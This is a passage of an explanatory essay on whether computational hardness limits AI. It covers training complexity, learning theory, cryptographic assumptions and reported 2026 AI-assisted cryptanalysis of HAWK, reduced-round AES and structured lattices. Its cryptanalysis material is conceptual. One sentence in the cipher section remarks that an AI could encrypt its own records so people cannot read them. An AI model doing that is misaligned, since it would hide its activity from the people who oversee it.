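The size limit has a similar effect in an older result about neural networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ron Rivest studied a network with only three nodes. Two nodes add up weighted inputs and fire if the total reaches a threshold. The third outputs "yes" only if both fire. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network classify every training example correctly. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs, which has no upper limit.

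The proof uses a puzzle in which someone must colour each item in a set red or blue so that certain groups of items each contain both colours. Each input stands for an item.

1. The network must say "yes" when every input is 0, "no" when exactly one input is 1, and "yes" when the inputs for a whole group are 1.
2. For each item alone, at least one of the first two nodes must therefore stay silent. Colour the item red if the first node does, and blue otherwise.
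3. If a group were all red, each of its items alone would push the first node's total below the threshold. All of them together would push it lower still, so the network would wrongly say "no" to the group.

Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid colouring, and any valid colouring gives weights that fit.

Blum and Rivest also found that a larger set of weights can make training easier. In another hard case, the third node fires when exactly one of the other two does. A single node can do everything this network does if it also has a weight for each pair of inputs, and linear programming finds those weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, the single node has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 in the original network.

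Developers train modern networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When a network has many more weights than training examples, a vast number of weight settings fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent usually finds one. Since 2018 several groups have proved that gradient descent will find one if the network is wide enough. One early proof required a width that grew as the sixth power of the number of examples, or about 10¹⁸ nodes for 1,000 examples, so it hardly applies to networks of realistic size.

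Large language models often have fewer weights than examples. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It can't predict every token correctly, but an approximate fit is still useful. Blum and Rivest's theorem is only about perfect fits. In the worst case, though, approximate fits are hard to find too. Theorists proved in 2006 that it can be NP-hard to find weights for a single node that get 51% of the examples right, even when some weights get 99% right.

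Much therefore depends on the data. Suppose a learner sees strings of 100 bits, each labeled by whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. Solving simultaneous equations would reveal the subset after a little over 100 examples. But *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, explains that a gradient-based method can't learn the rule in polynomial time. A guess at the subset that is wrong about only one bit gives the right label exactly half the time, so the learner gets almost no sign that it is close.

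Human text is easier to learn from, because partial knowledge improves a model's predictions. Knowing which words are common helps a little, knowing some grammar helps more, and knowing facts helps further. Written-out steps can also turn a hard problem into an easy one. If each parity example showed the running answer after every bit, the learner could work out separately whether each bit belonged to the subset.

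But theorists can't yet say in general which real datasets gradient descent will learn from, or fully explain why trained networks do well on new examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 images random labels and trained standard networks on them. The networks memorised the labels, but this didn't help them predict the labels of new images. With the correct labels, the same kinds of network learned rules that worked well on new images. So network size and training method alone can't explain the difference.

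### What human minds prove

Human minds exist, so some physical process can produce them. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into an argument against the claim that producing human-level language is intractable:

1. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language.
2. Suppose that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP.
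3. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in so much luck. A simpler response is to reject the second step. Evolution had to solve only one case of the problem, and one success doesn't show that every case is easy. Unlike Ingenia, evolution didn't have to copy an existing mind. Luck is also hard to rule out entirely, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved.

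Childhood is harder for van Rooij and colleagues to explain. Children learn human-like behaviour in about 20 years, partly from examples, and Ingenia may use any method, including the one children use. If a child's learning is a computation, as van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions suggest, then an efficient method for learning human behaviour already exists. They could reply that evolution provides most of what a child needs before birth. In the extreme case, a learner could have a complete program for a human mind built in and output it without using the examples. That would technically solve Ingenia's problem for human behaviour, but someone would still have to discover the program, and van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't measure how hard that is.

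The existence of people also doesn't settle how much computing it would take to build a human-level AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated very roughly that repeating the evolution of brains would take 10⁴¹ operations, while a brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, a computer would need 3 million billion years to repeat evolution and about 12 days to match the brain's 30 years. An engineer who had to repeat evolution would have no chance, but one who knew how to give an AI a baby's starting point might need very little computing.

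The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, so it can contribute no more information than that to a baby's brain. But there are about 2^(6 billion) possible texts of that length, and nobody knows how to write one that does the same job on a computer. Engineers don't have to find an exact equivalent of the genome, and gradient descent is a much more directed search than random mutation. So far, though, gradient descent has led to systems that need far more data than people do. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla learned from about 14,000 times as many tokens.

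### What trained systems can do

Language models already seem to pass the theorem's test for written language. Suppose the situation is a piece of human text and the behaviour is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. A random guess is right once in 100,000 tries, and language models do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues would object that text from the internet is a poor record of human behaviour, because it leaves out much of the context. They also argue that any AI produced this way will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But even a very good model could be wrong in that many, because there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations of 1,000 bits. If it failed in one in a million of them, it would still fail in about 10²⁹⁵. The theorem's test averages over the situations that people actually meet.

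Trained systems have also done work that would be remarkable for a person. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with help from Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near a point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. In the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place.

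A result like this is evidence that the model has human-level ability in mathematics, but not that it thinks like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as one target, but their doubts are much stronger for "human-like". York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes mismatches between the primate brain and artificial networks for vision, even though such networks are now the leading models of how the brain sees. These mismatches are a problem when a network is used to explain human vision, but may not matter when it only needs to recognise objects.

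## What does the security of cryptography tell us about the limits of AI?

Some codes have withstood decades of attack by skilled cryptographers. If those codes are secure, there are tasks that no AI can do in a reasonable time, however clever it is. But nobody has proved that they are secure, and in 2026 AI systems found weaknesses that experts had missed.

### Why codes need more than P ≠ NP

P ≠ NP is a claim about the hardest inputs, which could be very rare. If only one key in a billion were hard to find, P ≠ NP could still be true, but someone who picked a key at random would almost certainly get one that is easy to find.

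A code also has to be easy for its intended readers to decipher. Random formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable seem hard for everyone to solve, including the person who generated them, so they are poorly suited to cryptography. A cryptographer needs to choose the answer first and then produce a hard problem from it.

A one-way function does this. Let x be a random string of n bits, and let f be a function that a computer can calculate quickly. An attacker A sees f(x) and tries to find any input that gives the same output. The function is one-way if, for every polynomial-time attacker A and every fixed d,

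Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/n^d

once n is large enough. Multiplying two large random primes is the best-known candidate.

If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. A computer can quickly check whether an input gives the observed output, so P = NP would let an attacker quickly find such an input bit by bit, as with SAT in section one. But nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough for one-way functions to exist.

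### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 essay describes five worlds that are consistent with what theorists can prove. The last column of the table shows what an AI could do in each world, assuming that the fast algorithms are practical and the AI has them.

| World | What is true there | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something just as useful | find any answer that it can quickly check, including any secret key |
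| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | solve nearly every problem that anyone can generate, and break codes |
| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | break codes, but still fail at many other problems |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | read secrets that strangers agree on in public, but not those that people share in advance |
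| Cryptomania | public-key encryption exists | read neither kind |

Impagliazzo imagines a teacher who wants to embarrass a brilliant pupil, the young Gauss, with a problem he can't solve. In Heuristica, the teacher would need about as long to find such a problem as Gauss would need to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily find one but can't show the class the answer. In Minicrypt, the teacher can easily find one and show the answer too. In Cryptomania, the teacher and another pupil can agree on a problem and its answer while Gauss listens, and he still can't solve it.

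In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin showed that, without one-way functions, a computer could learn to predict the output of almost any efficient random process about as well as someone who knew how the process worked. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so an AI there could be an excellent forecaster and still be unable to schedule an airline's flights well.

Most researchers think we live in Cryptomania. Minicrypt is the main alternative, because there are many ways to scramble data but only a few known ways to build public-key encryption.

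### Tasks that defeat every efficient reasoner

AES, the standard cipher for data on the internet, has keys of at least 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ keys of that length, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years.

The defender can cancel that million-fold speed-up by adding 20 bits to the key. AES does 14 rounds of scrambling with a 256-bit key and ten with a 128-bit key, so the longer key makes encryption take about 40% more work, but a search of all the keys takes 2¹²⁸ times as much. To read the message without the key, an attacker would need a much better method than trying every key.

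If there is no fast way to break strong ciphers, anyone with a cheap laptop can set a problem that the most capable AI can't solve. An AI could likewise encrypt its own records so that people can't read them. But strong ciphers don't confine an AI, because computer systems are usually breached through software flaws and people's mistakes.

### Rules that nobody can learn from examples

Secure cryptography also limits learning. A pseudorandom function is a rule with a short secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, even someone who can choose the inputs. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali built such a function from a generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 random-looking bits. Researchers later showed that any one-way function can be turned into such a generator.

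1. Start with a 128-bit key and stretch it to 256 bits.
2. If the first bit of the input is 0, keep the left half of the result. If it is 1, keep the right half.
3. Stretch the half you kept, use the next bit of the input to choose again, and continue to the end of the input. The last half is the output.

With a 64-bit input, the rule takes only 64 rounds, but it defines about 18 billion billion outputs.

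A pseudorandom function is one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random function. An efficient AI therefore cannot learn to predict the first bit of the function's output on new inputs with 51% accuracy, even after seeing that bit for many other inputs. If it could, anyone could use its predictions to distinguish the function from a truly random one, on which no learner can beat 50%.

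The examples contain enough information to learn the rule. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so by the earlier bound from Blumer and colleagues, about 9,300 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any key that fits them all gives a rule that is right at least 99% of the time. The learner's only problem is finding such a key.

In a 1994 paper, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a public-key code also contains a rule that is hard to learn. In a toy version of RSA, the public key is the number 33 and the exponent 3. To encrypt a number, you cube it and take the remainder after dividing by 33. The table shows four messages.

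| Message | Encrypted message | Is the message odd or even? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | even |
| 5 | 26 | odd |
| 6 | 18 | even |
| 7 | 13 | odd |

The owner of the code knows a secret exponent, 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. So a short rule connects the second column to the third: raise the number to the seventh power, divide by 33, and check whether the remainder is odd.

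An attacker can make as many such examples as they like, because anyone can encrypt messages. If an AI could learn the rule from examples, it could tell whether a stranger's message was odd or even. With real RSA keys, predicting this only slightly better than chance would be enough to recover whole messages. Learning the rule is therefore as hard as breaking RSA. Kearns and Valiant extended the result to rules that a neural network with a small, fixed number of layers can represent.

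This result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, unlike Blum and Rivest's theorem about three-node networks. A learner with a much larger network would still fail, because any efficient program that predicted the labels would break the code. But examples that included the intermediate steps of decryption would reveal the secret exponent.

These results show that no AI can learn every simple rule from examples. They are little evidence about whether an AI can learn the rules that govern weather, language or disease, since nobody designed those to be hard to learn.

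### What a practical SAT algorithm would break

A practical SAT algorithm would find an AES key from a small sample of text and its encrypted version. Encrypting one 128-bit block with AES-128 takes roughly 34,000 logic gates. Two blocks are almost always enough to identify the key, and the formula for both would have about 70,000 variables. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, an algorithm that took N⁴ steps for N variables would find the key in about 24 seconds.

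With the same N⁴ algorithm, learning the 500-gate circuit in the earlier example would take 460 million years. A SAT algorithm could therefore be far too slow for learning and still break most of the world's codes. Longer keys would then add little security, because if doubling the key length doubled the size of the formula, the attacker's work would rise only 16-fold.

The algorithm would break public-key encryption too, since a computer can quickly check whether a private key matches a public one. It could forge digital signatures, which websites and software companies use to prove who they are. It could also recover passwords from the scrambled versions that websites store.

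The one-time pad would survive. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and the users never reuse any part of it. Suppose the message is ATTACK and the key is QHBXME. Moving each letter of the message forward in the alphabet by the position of the matching key letter, counting A as 0, gives QAUXOO. But the key NWPTBL turns DEFEND into QAUXOO as well. Every six-letter message has some key that produces this text, and all keys are equally likely.

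A SAT algorithm could find a key for any message the attacker guessed, but the attacker couldn't tell from the encrypted text which guess was right. More computing can't supply the missing information. The disadvantage is that the users have to share a new key as long as everything they want to send. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any cipher with this perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message.

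### Optiland

In practice, people have made great progress on NP-complete problems without breaking good codes. In a December 2020 post on Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow pointed to the shortest tour of nearly 50,000 UK pubs, AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, and advances in machine learning. He later called this "Optiland", since it seems to offer many of the benefits of P = NP while codes stay secure.

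Commenters under the post discussed why factoring seems harder in practice than the travelling-salesman problem, even though factoring probably isn't NP-complete. A route 1% longer than the shortest is still useful, but a number close to a prime factor is worthless. The people who make RSA keys also choose numbers that are hard to factor, while the stops in a real routing problem, such as a tour of England's pubs, weren't placed to make the problem hard.

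Fortnow had described Optiland as both Heuristica and Cryptomania. In 2024, again on Computational Complexity, he corrected this because the two worlds can't coexist: NP problems are easy on average in Heuristica, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. "Easy on average" here covers any collection of problems that a computer can efficiently generate, including the ones cryptographers generate. Fortnow suggested that theorists might need a new world, perhaps called "Practica", for problems that people can solve in practice but not on average in this sense.

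SAT researchers had told him that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard. Nobody has turned that into a precise theory. One commenter said it is easy to write small formulas that SAT solvers can't solve, but programmers ignore them because they don't come up in industry. Another said that solvers often fail in practice too, but people rarely publish the failures. Optiland may therefore look better than it is.

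Cryptographers choose the hardest problems they can find, which weakens the argument that secure codes imply narrow limits on AI. Most engineering and business problems were not chosen for their difficulty, though some may be just as hard by accident.

### What Claude found in July 2026

Nobody has proved that these codes are secure, so the evidence is mostly that skilled people have failed to break them. AI has started to add to that evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks developed by its Claude Mythos Preview model, each at a cost of about $100,000.

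The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a future standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Leiden University (2026) explains that HAWK's designers started with a highly structured lattice and hid it with a transformation. The scheme's security depended on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways.

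Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but hadn't shown whether anyone could find one. Claude found one after about 60 hours. One copy of Claude had rejected the idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The person in charge wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

The table shows the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin*, a Polish news report, gives the figures for the two larger versions.

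| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

That is a 67-million-fold reduction for the test version. According to The Hacker News' *claude ai just cracked post quantum* (2026), the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-512 is still impractical to break, since 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years at 10¹⁸ a second. Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size, though the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%. Larger keys would restore the lost security, but small keys were HAWK's main attraction.

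PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

The second attack was on a weakened version of AES-128 that does seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It improves a method called a meet-in-the-middle attack, which uses memory to save time. For example, suppose someone encrypts a message twice, with two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2¹¹² trials. An attacker who knows both the message and its encrypted version can instead encrypt the message with every possible first key and store the results. The attacker then decrypts the encrypted version with every possible second key and looks for a match. This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations and a very large table.

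In the earlier attack on seven-round AES, one stage had to look up 256 guesses in such a table. Claude found a way to calculate a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 guesses, so one lookup is enough. This fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the single lookup and some other savings make the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack is still impractical. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks of data, which would take over a million years at 10¹⁸ blocks a second, and Claude's improvement doesn't reduce the number of blocks. The attack also doesn't apply to the full ten rounds.

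Anthropic also reports preliminary attacks on other weakened ciphers. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. None of this work affects any system in use, and the HAWK attack doesn't carry over to the other signature schemes that NIST was considering.

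### How much these attacks prove

In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the HAWK result very meaningful but the AES result a modest constant-factor improvement. He finds the HAWK attack worrying because Claude needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied known tools more thoroughly than people had, and many other schemes may have weaknesses of the same kind.

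Green expects ciphers such as AES to resist attack better than public-key codes. Designers make these ciphers messy on purpose, and can make them messier. Public-key codes need a problem that is easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without the secret key. People know only a handful of suitable problems, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain undiscovered.

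He also thinks checking results is now the bottleneck. Anyone can run the HAWK attack to see whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack is too large to run. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

An AI may also seem to discover an attack that it has only read about. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, includes the scheme AIMer to test for this. Researchers published an efficient attack on AIMer after the reported end of the models' training data, and none of the five models tested reproduced it. But two of them independently found a new attack that recovers the full key of the cipher SpoC. So models can find new attacks, though results on the benchmark's easier tasks probably overstate how often they do.

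### Could public-key encryption be impossible?

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) suggests that we may live in Minicrypt. Any mathematical structure that lets strangers agree on a secret in public might also let an eavesdropper work it out. The essay argues that AI could discover this because a computer can easily check whether an attack recovers the key, which gives developers a clear signal for training better models. AI could also do far more work than the few thousand people who publish cryptography research.

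As evidence, it lists schemes that have been broken or weakened. SIKE had passed early rounds of NIST's review, but in 2022 an attack broke it in an hour on an ordinary computer. In August 2026, researchers who used AI published an attack on McEliece, a scheme nearly 50 years old. By their preliminary estimates, finding a key would take less computation than NIST's security threshold requires.

These failures are weak evidence for Minicrypt, because each attack used the details of one scheme and Minicrypt requires every possible scheme to fail. But enough separate failures could have much the same practical effect as Minicrypt, since NIST says that replacing a widely used code takes 10 to 20 years.

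Even in Minicrypt, strangers could get a little protection from a method that Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s. Alice publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a number and a secret key. Bob solves one at random and announces its number, so Alice knows which key he has. Each of them has done about a million steps. An eavesdropper would have to solve about half the puzzles to find the right one, which takes 500 billion steps. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later proved that, if the users rely only on the one-way function's inputs and outputs and not on how it works inside, no method can make the eavesdropper's work grow faster than the square of theirs. A much better method needs more mathematical structure, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

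### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm is the clearest example of an attack that exploits such structure. It factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern of remainders. For the number 33, it could work as follows.

1. Take the powers of 5 and divide each by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 10.
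2. Take the remainder halfway through, 23. Since the tenth power leaves a remainder of 1, so does 23².
3. Therefore 33 divides 23² − 1, which equals 22 × 24. The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, and the largest that divides both 24 and 33 is 3.

The last step uses the same trick with squares as the quadratic sieve. An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the period for a 600-digit number. A quantum computer can work with a huge number of powers at once and make their amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period. The steps required grow roughly as the cube of the number's length. Elliptic-curve codes, the other main public-key codes in use, have a similar repeating pattern and can be broken in the same way. AES has no known pattern of this kind, so the main quantum threat to it is Grover's much smaller speed-up.

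The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break public-key cryptography has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. ShiftArray's *Quantum Computing May Be Closer to Breaking Modern Cryptography Than Previously Thought* reports that researchers from Google and elsewhere substantially lowered the estimate for 256-bit elliptic curves in April 2026, though such an attack still wasn't practical. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once a large enough quantum computer exists.

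In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has found a practical break.

### The attack on structured lattices

Anthropic's actual result, released on 30 November, concerned the cryptography meant to replace RSA. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient. An unreleased Claude model had helped find a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

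*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson's account of how the number of steps in the attack grows. For a structured lattice of degree n and fixed rank r, it grows quasi-polynomially, as n^(O(log n)). If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, raising n from 256 to 1,024 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, whereas an attack taking 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. But the number of steps is also exponential in a polynomial of r. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and reaches its higher security levels by raising r from 2 to 3 or 4, so its larger versions increase the parameter in which the attack is still exponential.

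In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work describe the computation it requires as "galactic". Against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), reviewers said that the quantum computer would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

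The reviewers still expect someone to improve the attack soon, but don't know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. They recommend continuing to replace RSA, because Shor's algorithm needs a far smaller quantum computer. They also suggest combining codes that depend on different mathematical problems, so an attacker would have to break all of them.

According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on an ordinary computer against any mainstream lattice code. These changes in confidence fit the worry that structure helps attackers. But the greater confidence in unstructured lattices is also evidence against Minicrypt, because they support public-key encryption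 too, though less efficiently.

AES, digital signatures and other tools that need only one-way functions could survive even if public-key encryption failed altogether. Two people could still meet, exchange a 256-bit key and then send each other messages that no AI could read. People who had never met would need a trusted company to give them both a key, and that company could read their messages. AI Frontiers proposes splitting the job among, say, five companies in different countries, at least three of which would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key.
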